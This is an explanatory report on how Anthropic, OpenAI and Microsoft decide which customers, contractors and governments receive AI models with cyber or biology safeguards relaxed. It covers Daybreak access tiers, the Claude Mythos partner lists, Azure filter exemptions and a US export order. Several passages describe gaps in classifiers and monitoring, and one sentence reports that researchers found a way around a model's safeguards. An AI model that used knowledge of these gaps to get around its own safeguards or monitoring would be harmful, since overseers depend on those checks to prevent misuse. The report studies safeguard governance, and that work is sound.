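Very little outside checking could have caught the omission in February. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and development, with access to non-public material, but the contractor platforms belonged in the analysis of weapons risk. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to criticise part of that report, but Clubic points out that this part was the section on misalignment, not the one on biological weapons.

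### Whether anyone now has to approve the setting

None of the published accounts describes a new approval step, such as a named owner for the setting, a required signature or a list of platforms allowed to use it. They do establish that the gap ended in April 2026. The public learned of it about four months later. Anthropic's footnote about infiltrating a vendor applies only to the period before April, which suggests that the company also tightened contractor screening then, but the accounts don't describe what changed.

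Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post about other incidents, describes the measures closest to a remedy. Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the company intends, and has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. These measures concern employees and agents, and Anthropic does not present them as a response to the contractor gap.

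Still, a technical control of this sort would suit the contractor case better than an approval form alone, because an engineer who doesn't realise that a setting grants an exemption won't ask anyone to approve it. If the software could not run without classifiers until a named person had signed for a particular platform, the engineer would have to ask, and Anthropic would have a record of who approved the exemption. Anthropic could also separate blocking from logging, so that a team that needs unblocked answers for testing could not turn off the logging too.

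Other developers may have the same problem if they send contractors through an internal route. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. The Next Web reported that, as of mid-August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

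## OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity and life sciences

OpenAI's customers have to apply for trusted access, whereas Anthropic's contractors received unblocked models without asking for them. OpenAI has published the application routes, many of the conditions and the contract terms for its cyber and biology programmes. It does not say in its help pages or those terms which team decides on applications.

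### How the cyber programme grew

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It soon made plans to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco among the companies that had joined the expanded programme. These companies have important systems to defend and are also customers that any AI developer would like to keep.

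Many defenders still found that the leading models refused their requests. In August OpenAI split the programme, by then part of a larger offering called Daybreak, into two tiers, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Daybreak Blue loosens the blocks on general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and covers penetration testing and exploit development. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered this access:

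| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

It is unclear how much protection a Blue exemption removes. Axios wrote that the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol lacks the model's system-level cyber guardrails, but OpenAI wrote in November that most existing safeguards still apply to the tier. Both could be true if Axios meant only the cyber classifiers and Blue keeps other protections, such as account monitoring.

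### Applying as an individual, a company or a government

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, protect their account with a physical security key and pass an identity check. People who already had access had until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security rules. These steps confirm the applicant's identity and make the account hard to steal, but they reveal little about the applicant's intentions. OpenAI may also ask about the planned work. Applicants check the result on their account's status page, so software could make some of these decisions. OpenAI does not say whether a person reviews each one.

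OpenAI also says that some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", although individuals can't apply for it. Someone at the company can therefore grant access to this more dangerous tier outside the published process. OpenAI doesn't give criteria for these exceptions or say who grants them.

A company starts with an intake form, which one of its administrators must approve and submit. Persona, an outside verification service, then emails the company's contact to confirm that the business is genuine. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next step as "internal eligibility and suitability checks", after which the company learns whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Whoever carries out those checks is the approver or at least advises them.

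OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor accounts for public benefit, which Anthropic's published vetting criteria of May 2025 left out. It could also favour large security firms over a small hospital that only wants to protect its own network.

Once a customer is approved, its administrators still have to choose which staff or projects get the looser safeguards, much as they do in Anthropic's cyber programme. Red customers must also enforce single sign-on (one company-controlled login for all staff), and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts software requests only from internet addresses the customer has listed.

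Companies that use OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock ask Amazon's account team for access to Daybreak. Amazon's sales staff can argue for a customer, but OpenAI has to approve the customer.

Governments have a separate application route. Under the terms OpenAI was using in August 2026, they could use the programme only for defensive work that supported an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government had validated. The terms prohibited offensive operations, so an intelligence agency could not use its exemption to break into a foreign network. Contractors could take part only within the scope approved for the government work. The phrase "approved government mission" does not specify whether OpenAI or the government approves the mission.

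On all three routes, OpenAI reviews the request first and warns that "Approval is not automatic". It also says that a purchase or commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access. However, an approver could still count a valuable contract in an applicant's favour.

Neither the help pages nor the August terms offer rejected applicants an appeal. Approved customers can contact Support if the model still blocks a harmless request. A company that believes OpenAI has recorded its eligibility incorrectly should ask its account team to confirm it and, if necessary, send a correction request. Most corrections probably concern setup errors, such as access attached to the wrong project. But a company that wants a refusal reconsidered would naturally start with the same account team, which has a commercial reason to help.

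### What customers promise

Under the August terms, the customer warrants that everything on its form is true and agrees to report material changes. A false answer is a material breach of contract. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. OpenAI can, at its sole discretion, suspend or end access without a refund, or demand more documents. Bedrock customers accept the same cyber terms and a separate services agreement on Amazon's website.

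These promises give honest customers a reason to be careful. An attacker with a convincing front company would sign them anyway, so they cannot replace the review. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that it does not expect its extra checks to prevent all misuse.

The customer also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders bring claims over use that broke the cyber terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. If a penetration tester at a Red customer attacked a hospital and the hospital sued OpenAI, the tester's employer would have to cover OpenAI's costs. This encourages employers to supervise their staff, but it also weakens one of the approver's reasons for caution by reducing what a bad approval could cost OpenAI. The effect is probably modest, because a small consultancy could not pay for a major attack and OpenAI's reputation would suffer whoever paid.

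### When the programme and the product share a name

In June 2026, OpenAI described Trusted Access for Cyber as "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak", meaning that it set the rules for who could use the Daybreak offering. By 21 November, the help page described Daybreak Access as the trusted access programme itself. Nine days later, the page began by describing Daybreak as OpenAI's "cybersecurity product suite", with tools for scanning code and testing defences. The application form's title included Trusted Access for Cyber in August, but is now "Request Daybreak Access".

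Other material from the autumn also presents Daybreak as a commercial product. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, compared OpenAI's plan to pair a cyber model with a cyber product to its pairing of GPT models with ChatGPT. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, has a "Join Daybreak" button that leads to the exemption form.

The shared name suggests that product staff have more say over the programme than they did in June. A manager responsible for Daybreak's growth would want more organisations to use it, and each refusal would work against that goal. If the same manager also ran the reviews, they would have a direct conflict of interest.

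But the wording is not proof that anyone has this double role. Companies rename products for marketing reasons without moving staff, and a separate safeguards team could review applications for a product it does not own. OpenAI still uses "Trusted Access" for the part of Daybreak that needs approval. The June wording seems more consistent with independent review, but it did not name an approver either.

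The OpenAI job advertisements discussed earlier don't show who makes the final decision on a Daybreak application. The cyber operations job sounds like safeguards work, while the biosecurity job is in product policy.

The conflict of interest is greater in Daybreak's partner programme. Ordinary customers may not build their exempted access into services for others, but partners can embed OpenAI's models in products they sell. One approval could therefore give many organisations that OpenAI has never vetted access to the models' cyber abilities, and each of them could bring in revenue. OpenAI says only that "the OpenAI team" reviews applicants. It says that its cyber deployment engineering team helps partners build their products and safeguards, but does not name that team as the approver.

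In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI also offers subsidies to nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and maintainers of open-source software. The subsidies help applicants with little money take part, but they do not guarantee access to a model.

### What the Safety Advisory Group reviews

OpenAI's highest-level published process for judging such risks is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. In August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

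Under version 2, staff test a new model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. At the High threshold in cybersecurity, for example, a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well the protections work and what risk remains.

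The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The group sends its recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which makes the final decision and can reject them. The framework's main text does not specify which executives this means and leaves the details to an appendix. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can also delay a major model release until its safety concerns are resolved.

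The group is therefore an internal adviser, and leaders who are also responsible for the company's revenue can overrule it. It may consult independent experts, but the main text does not require it to.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to a single exemption. The framework covers new or updated deployments that could reach a danger threshold and whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally and any significant deployment change that makes an existing model's earlier reports outdated.

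Creating Daybreak Red could meet that test because it gives vetted organisations a model with fewer blocks, but approving one more security firm for Red normally would not. The framework lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, an argument that the people who get a model will not use it to cause severe harm. Once the group has accepted that argument for a tier, the existing report covers each new customer. The group would assess whether the vetting method is good enough, and somebody else would apply it.

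The framework sets out an escalation path for programmes and launches, but not for individual applicants. If a reviewer refused a bank's application and the bank's account team objected, the main text has no provision for sending the dispute to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Under their published duties, neither body would normally learn that the bank had applied.

An unusual exemption might still reach the group. A contract that gave a very large customer its own safeguard settings could count as a significant change, and the group decides ambiguous cases about whether a model is covered. OpenAI's staff can also report violations of the framework or concerns about how the company implements it. An analyst who thought reviewers were approving applicants carelessly could report this without proving that any one approval broke a rule.

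If OpenAI lowers its safeguard requirements for everyone because a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections, it has to acknowledge this publicly. The main text doesn't require a public acknowledgment when OpenAI exempts one customer.

### Who chose Astra's testers

Astra tested this process at the highest level of risk. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had them, making Astra the first OpenAI model to receive this rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

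Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still preparing the next version less than two weeks before it rated Astra Critical, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI did describe its safeguards for critical capabilities in the September announcement. It also said it would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

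In its Daybreak help pages, OpenAI does not say who chose the testers. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have advised on the conditions of release, and leadership would have made the final decision. Choosing the testers is a separate task, and leadership may have approved a list of names, or only a maximum number of testers and the criteria for others to use in choosing them.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the organisations that got early access to a previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, as "trusted customer partners". Like Anthropic's condition of an established relationship, that selection favoured existing customers, which hints at how OpenAI may choose organisations for later models.

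By 21 November, Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals, and OpenAI was working on extending this to Blue. By 30 November, it had done so for Blue users in organisations that also had Red approval. This looks like a cautious step, since those organisations had already passed the stricter checks. But it still widened access to a Critical model, and OpenAI does not explain on the help page who approved the change. Under the framework, it is a matter of judgement whether the change was significant enough to need a new Safeguards Report.

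OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and rated it Critical too, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers had used the new model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. At first only select Red customers could use the model, but OpenAI promised to extend access to the rest over the coming weeks. At the end of November each organisation still needed a separate approval.

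That extra approval matters because exemptions can outlast the models that reviewers had in mind. Suppose a reviewer admitted a firm to Red in September, when the most dangerous specialised model it could receive was GPT-5.6 Cyber. If OpenAI later dropped the extra approval, the firm would get a Critical model because of a decision about a High one. That decision might be too lenient for the new model even if it was sound in September.

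### Access for life sciences

Under OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, models could give vetted institutions more detailed answers on sensitive topics. OpenAI still blocked requests involving weaponisation and other acute risks, and monitored for abuse. It has since built two larger access routes, one for its general-purpose models and one for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug discovery.

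For the general-purpose models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable organisation and a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. Under the terms, applicants confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. As in the cyber terms, OpenAI can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

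The test for GPT-Rosalind was stricter, at least during the research preview that began in April 2026. Applicants had to show legitimate research with clear public benefit, strong governance and tight control over who used the model, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. A vaccine developer could pass either test, but a company doing routine commercial biology could easily meet the mission requirement and might still struggle to show a clear public benefit.

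OpenAI told preview applicants that "a member of our team" would review their submission, a description that could fit someone in safeguards, product or sales. The company required each applicant to designate someone accountable for safety and oversight, but the form did not name that person's counterpart at OpenAI.

In September OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October (update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026)). An approval can now bring in revenue from use of the model, though some approvals bring in little or none. OpenAI offers free seats to academic laboratories at US universities and, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, pays for trusted developers to build defences against biological threats.

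Organisations now apply for one of two tiers, Discovery or Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has released to a limited set of approved organisations. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. Neither tier lets customers offer the models to outside users, and GPT-Rosalind is not available through Bedrock.

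Each tier has its own biological safeguards, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* does not list them, so it is unclear from that page whether the old block on weaponisation still applies in full to Research users. According to the page, OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research. The company seems to rely more on vetting for Research. This would be reasonable if the vetting were very reliable, but an organisation wrongly approved for Research, the higher tier, would have the stronger models and face less monitoring.

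The Preparedness Framework applies to biology as it does to cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group could review the Research tier's safeguards before launch, but it would not normally review a laboratory's application to join the tier.

Marlow Vaccines, the invented company from earlier sections, could apply through OpenAI's website or contact the sales team first. After verification, it would describe its research and how it wanted OpenAI to handle its data. If OpenAI approved, an owner or administrator at Marlow would have to accept the terms and acknowledge the prices before anyone could use the model. Approval would not automatically include zero data retention, so Marlow's lawyers would have to settle that separately. OpenAI suggests contacting the account team with such questions.

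If OpenAI refused, Marlow would have to follow the instructions in the decision notice, and could ask Support if the next step was unclear. The notice might include instructions for an appeal, but OpenAI's public page does not guarantee one. Marlow could also apply again, but the same person might read the second application.

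## Claude Mythos: choosing who gets a model with fewer cyber safeguards

The exemption in this case is access to a separate product, Claude Mythos Preview. Applicants to OpenAI's programmes fill in a form, but when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had already picked its main partners and more than 40 other organisations that would get the model. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, but the general public could not use the model.

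Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, as OpenAI later did with Astra's full cyber capabilities. The model can find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working exploits for them with little human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a programme of the same name that lets chosen organisations use the model to find and fix such flaws before attackers have similar tools.

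Partners got the model with its cyber classifiers set to monitor requests but not block them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the classifiers looked for three kinds of request, ranging in severity from searching for vulnerabilities to work that is almost never benign, such as writing computer worms. Anthropic let all three through so that defenders could work without interruption, but kept its biological and chemical classifiers on. It therefore relied mainly on monitoring and its choice of partners to prevent cyber misuse.

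### How Anthropic chose the organisations

At launch, Anthropic described the 40 or so additional organisations as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and gave more detail in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's test was whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of the new partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list.

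The test measures how much harm an attack on an organisation would do. This is a good guide to which organisations most need the model, but not to whether their staff can be trusted with it. A water company could serve millions of people and still have weak controls on its employees. Anthropic wrote that it vetted partners carefully, and the unpublished security requirements may deal with this.

Anthropic also can't have chosen the organisations using the criteria alone. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools, and it had admitted about 200 organisations. Someone had to rank the candidates, but Anthropic did not name a person or team in either announcement.

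Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and the company was still building a formal application programme in June. Lobbying favours organisations that already know the company, as did Anthropic's requirement of an established relationship for biology exemptions.

Existing partners may have had influence too. Anthropic wrote that the June expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with them, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. If partners suggested whom to add, some had a conflict of interest. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, sell security products and would gain if their competitors had to wait for access. But Anthropic did not say what the partners contributed, and they may have shared only technical lessons.

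### A decision outside the scaling policy

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the April system card that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic assessed four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and automated research. It judged that catastrophic risk was low overall and that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. Cyberattacks were not among the four risks, so the policy gave Anthropic no reason to keep the model from the public.

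Some of the policy's steps did apply. Because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how it changed the company's last risk report. Specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination about the model's overall risk. Anthropic did not describe the officer as having any part in choosing partners.

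A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic published the discussion late. Anthropic treated 7 April as the release date and published the system card that day, but it wrote in the launch announcement that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. Whether Anthropic broke the policy depends on whether their access counted as a release. Either way, those partners had a model with unblocked cyber abilities before outsiders could read the assessment of its risks.

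Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily, so it was free to loosen the restriction. An employee who thought a particular partner was unsafe could hardly have reported the selection of that partner as noncompliance with the policy.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, starting with Glasswing members. The two share the same underlying model. On most interfaces, Fable's classifiers initially passed flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted.

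In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, models tried to exploit known flaws in an old version of Firefox with some of its defences removed. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On another set of exploit tasks, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. A security tester who wasn't on the Mythos list would therefore have been using Opus 4.8, which was about a tenth as successful on the Firefox task, and would still have had to join Anthropic's verification programme to use it for offensive work.

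The cyber blocks on Fable were voluntary too. Anthropic has a second set of rules, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which does cover cyberattacks and sorts models into two tiers. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that help with known attack methods but still need people to carry out large operations. It wrote that it had "chosen" to add further blocks because the model did so well in testing.

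Anthropic split the model into two versions, which let it sell the model widely without first building precise safeguards. This disadvantaged legitimate security workers whom Anthropic had not selected for Mythos.

### Partners that Anthropic depends on

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, and at least six had a financial tie to the company beyond using Mythos Preview. The cloud sales and the donation in the table are listed in the Glasswing announcement, and the investments in Anthropic's funding and partnership announcements between 2023 and 2025.

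| Launch partner | Financial tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Sells Claude through Bedrock; its parent company is an investor |
| Google | Sells Claude through Vertex AI; investor |
| Microsoft | Sells Claude through Foundry; committed to invest in 2025 |
| Nvidia | Committed to invest in 2025 |
| Cisco | Its investment arm is an investor |
| Linux Foundation | Channelled $2.5 million in donations from Anthropic to open-source security groups |
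| Apple, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Palo Alto Networks | Could become paying users of the model, like every other partner |

Most of these names would probably be on any sensible list. Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Apple, Google and Microsoft make many of those products, and the Linux Foundation supports Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. If Anthropic had excluded Google for being an investor, Chrome users would have been less safe. By Anthropic's count, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June.

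Anthropic also gave up revenue at first by offering up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million per organisation if split equally among the first 50 or so. But free credits are also a common way to win customers. Once they ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

The ties could still bias Anthropic's judgement. Customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so refusing one of these companies, or removing it after a violation, could cost Anthropic far more than the Mythos contract. Bias is probably most likely where the criteria don't clearly settle the choice. The criteria explain why Anthropic would want Microsoft, which makes Windows, but not why it picked JPMorganChase over other large banks or CrowdStrike over other security firms. Neither announcement listed any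 organisations Anthropic had turned down, so outsiders can't check whether similar organisations without ties were less likely to be accepted.

In June, Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards despite the embarrassment to Anthropic, and the US government responded by cutting off both Fable and Mythos.

### When the government took over the list

Until June, the US government's published role was consultation. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview's abilities with officials in April and worked with them before the expansion of 2 June. CyberScoop reported that the administration signed an executive order on AI security hours after Anthropic announced that expansion. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the order creates a mechanism for voluntary collaboration on releases. Nothing in Anthropic's announcements suggests that officials could veto a partner at this stage.

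On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and ordered the company to stop exporting both models. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, because US rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

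Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

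Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The administration held that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

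The finding concerned the safeguards on Fable. Mythos partners had never been subject to those safeguards, but they lost access too. This makes more sense if the government's main worry was diversion, since a foreign intelligence service would get more from the unblocked model.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed some partners back in a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Fortune (2026) reported, citing a copy seen by Bloomberg. Organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without an export licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable remained under the original order.

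This was a power to approve named organisations, and Lutnick is the only individual these accounts identify as having approved access to Mythos. Axios did not report who drew up the annex. Lutnick may have had a veto over names Anthropic proposed, or Anthropic may only have been carrying out the Commerce Department's selection.

More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The headline includes agencies among the recipients, which would make the government a beneficiary as well as the approver. The Commerce Department's criterion was also narrower than Anthropic's. It evaluated the risk of diversion, whereas Anthropic had chosen partners by considering how many people an attack on each organisation would hurt. The approved organisations were American, so Glasswing's foreign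 partners had to keep waiting for Mythos 5, however many people relied on their software.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says OpenAI had been asked to accept this limit, a weaker form of control than the licence requirement on Anthropic.

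Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, as he announced in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any partner, but it wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing. Officials therefore kept some influence over the list after their formal power ended.

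Anthropic also promised to let officials test future models and their safeguards earlier, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. These commitments give the government more information before a release, but no vote on individual customers.

### From a chosen list to open applications

Anthropic began to widen access in August. It offered Mythos 5's cyber abilities through security companies' products and an expanded verification programme, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it added Mythos 5.1 to all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program.

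An independent researcher can now apply for a Mythos model through the lowest tier. Safeguards now depend on the user's tier, so the researcher would face more blocks than a Glasswing partner did in April. The name "Mythos" therefore no longer shows how much protection an approver has removed.

Sales staff help deliver the model. Customers with a committed contract who use Mythos through another company's cloud must complete a form from their account team after Anthropic approves them for the programme. When the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic's help page directed customers with sales-managed accounts to their sales representative.

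Glasswing's existing members are moving to Specialized Access, the highest tier. New applicants for this tier must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what they can't do in the tier below. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough by itself. Anthropic chose many Glasswing members because the world depends on their software, and it does not specify in its October announcement whether they must meet the new requirements. If they don't have to, the Anthropic investors and cloud partners among them could keep its least restricted access under a looser standard than their competitors now face.

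The US government helps review new applications for this tier, and Anthropic does not explain who decides if the two disagree. Even if Anthropic has the final say, it has reason to be wary of approving an applicant over officials' objections, because Lutnick showed in June that he could shut off its best models in an afternoon.

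## Large customers, government contracts and the pressure to relax safeguards

Large customers can ask AI companies for different terms and take their business elsewhere if they don't get them. They lack the power the US government used in June 2026, when it made Anthropic shut off its best models with a letter. Microsoft lets some Azure customers switch off content filters. Anthropic has made two kinds of changes, neither of which removes a filter. It writes looser usage terms for some governments, which changes what their contracts permit, and it has redesigned its monitoring for companies that won't let it keep their data, which changes who investigates suspected misuse.

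### Microsoft's filters on Azure

Microsoft sells AI models, including OpenAI's, through Azure. Filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, screen prompts and answers, and a separate system monitors for abuse. Customers on Microsoft's support forum complain about filters on subjects such as violence and self-harm, so most of Microsoft's exemptions probably have little to do with weapons. They are still useful evidence because Microsoft openly states a commercial condition for getting one.

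Any Azure customer can adjust how severe content must be before a filter blocks it. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, or to modify the abuse monitoring. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners "managed by a Microsoft account team or under an eligible program", who must also meet further requirements. It doesn't identify the eligible programmes on the page that states this rule. For most applicants, then, eligibility depends on having an account team.

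Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes how the condition affected a Scottish start-up whose work involves sensitive data. Azure blocked one of its prompts and kept blocking it after staff had removed everything that might be misread. Bell applied to have the filters modified. Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and added that it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer. The reason concerned the start-up's commercial status, not its planned use of the model. A year earlier, however, a Microsoft moderator had told another applicant to contact the sales team to become managed, according to *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (坂井, 2025).

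Microsoft may have a good reason for the condition, because an account team knows who the customer is and someone at Microsoft can phone them if the monitoring finds something odd. But companies generally assign account managers to customers who spend a lot or might, and spending is a poor guide to trustworthiness. Anthropic's requirement of an established relationship for biology exemptions has the same weakness, though a small company can build up a record as a customer.

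Microsoft does not name the team that decides on applications. The best clue is a forum thread, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), in which a moderator wrote that a "Gating team" approves customers based on their use case. If that is right, sales staff control who may apply, but a different team makes the decision. This would be a real separation, but the moderator, whom Microsoft labels external staff, mentioned the team only in passing and did not say whom it reports to. An account manager could also help a customer write a persuasive application.

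The same thread shows how casually staff can recommend an exemption. Mujtaba had complained that the model refused harmless requests, such as booking medical appointments. Among other suggestions, the moderator recommended applying to disable content filtering to avoid false positives. The problem went away when Mujtaba moved the software to a different Azure region, so an exemption would have removed a safeguard to fix what looks like a technical fault.

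Microsoft warns that when a customer is exempt from abuse monitoring and no human reviews suspicious traffic, detection of abuse "may be less accurate". It notifies the customer of possible abuse and expects the customer to respond. For some advanced models, it may apply stricter criteria before it turns the monitoring off.

### Government contracts and the Defense Department dispute

Anthropic's usage policy is a set of rules that customers agree to follow, so it works only if customers obey it or Anthropic notices a breach and acts. A classifier, by contrast, blocks a forbidden request regardless of what the user has agreed to.

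Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company tailor its usage restrictions to a government agency's mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. For example, Anthropic may let a selected agency analyse foreign intelligence. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design and use, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations stay in place. The company made its first such exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies", according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*.

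When Anthropic considers an exception for an agency, it looks at whether the model suits the task, what the law allows the agency to do, which safeguards exist, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. It is sensible to ask about oversight of any powerful customer, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists an equivalent among its published criteria for companies. Anthropic does not say who at the company makes the judgment. The help page, dated March 2026, limits the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, one level below the protections that include the biological classifiers. Anthropic's main usage policy, as it stood in late November, repeats the clause on government contracts without that limit.

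Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 was about contractual limits of this kind, not classifiers. The department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the department and said it had kept similar limits.

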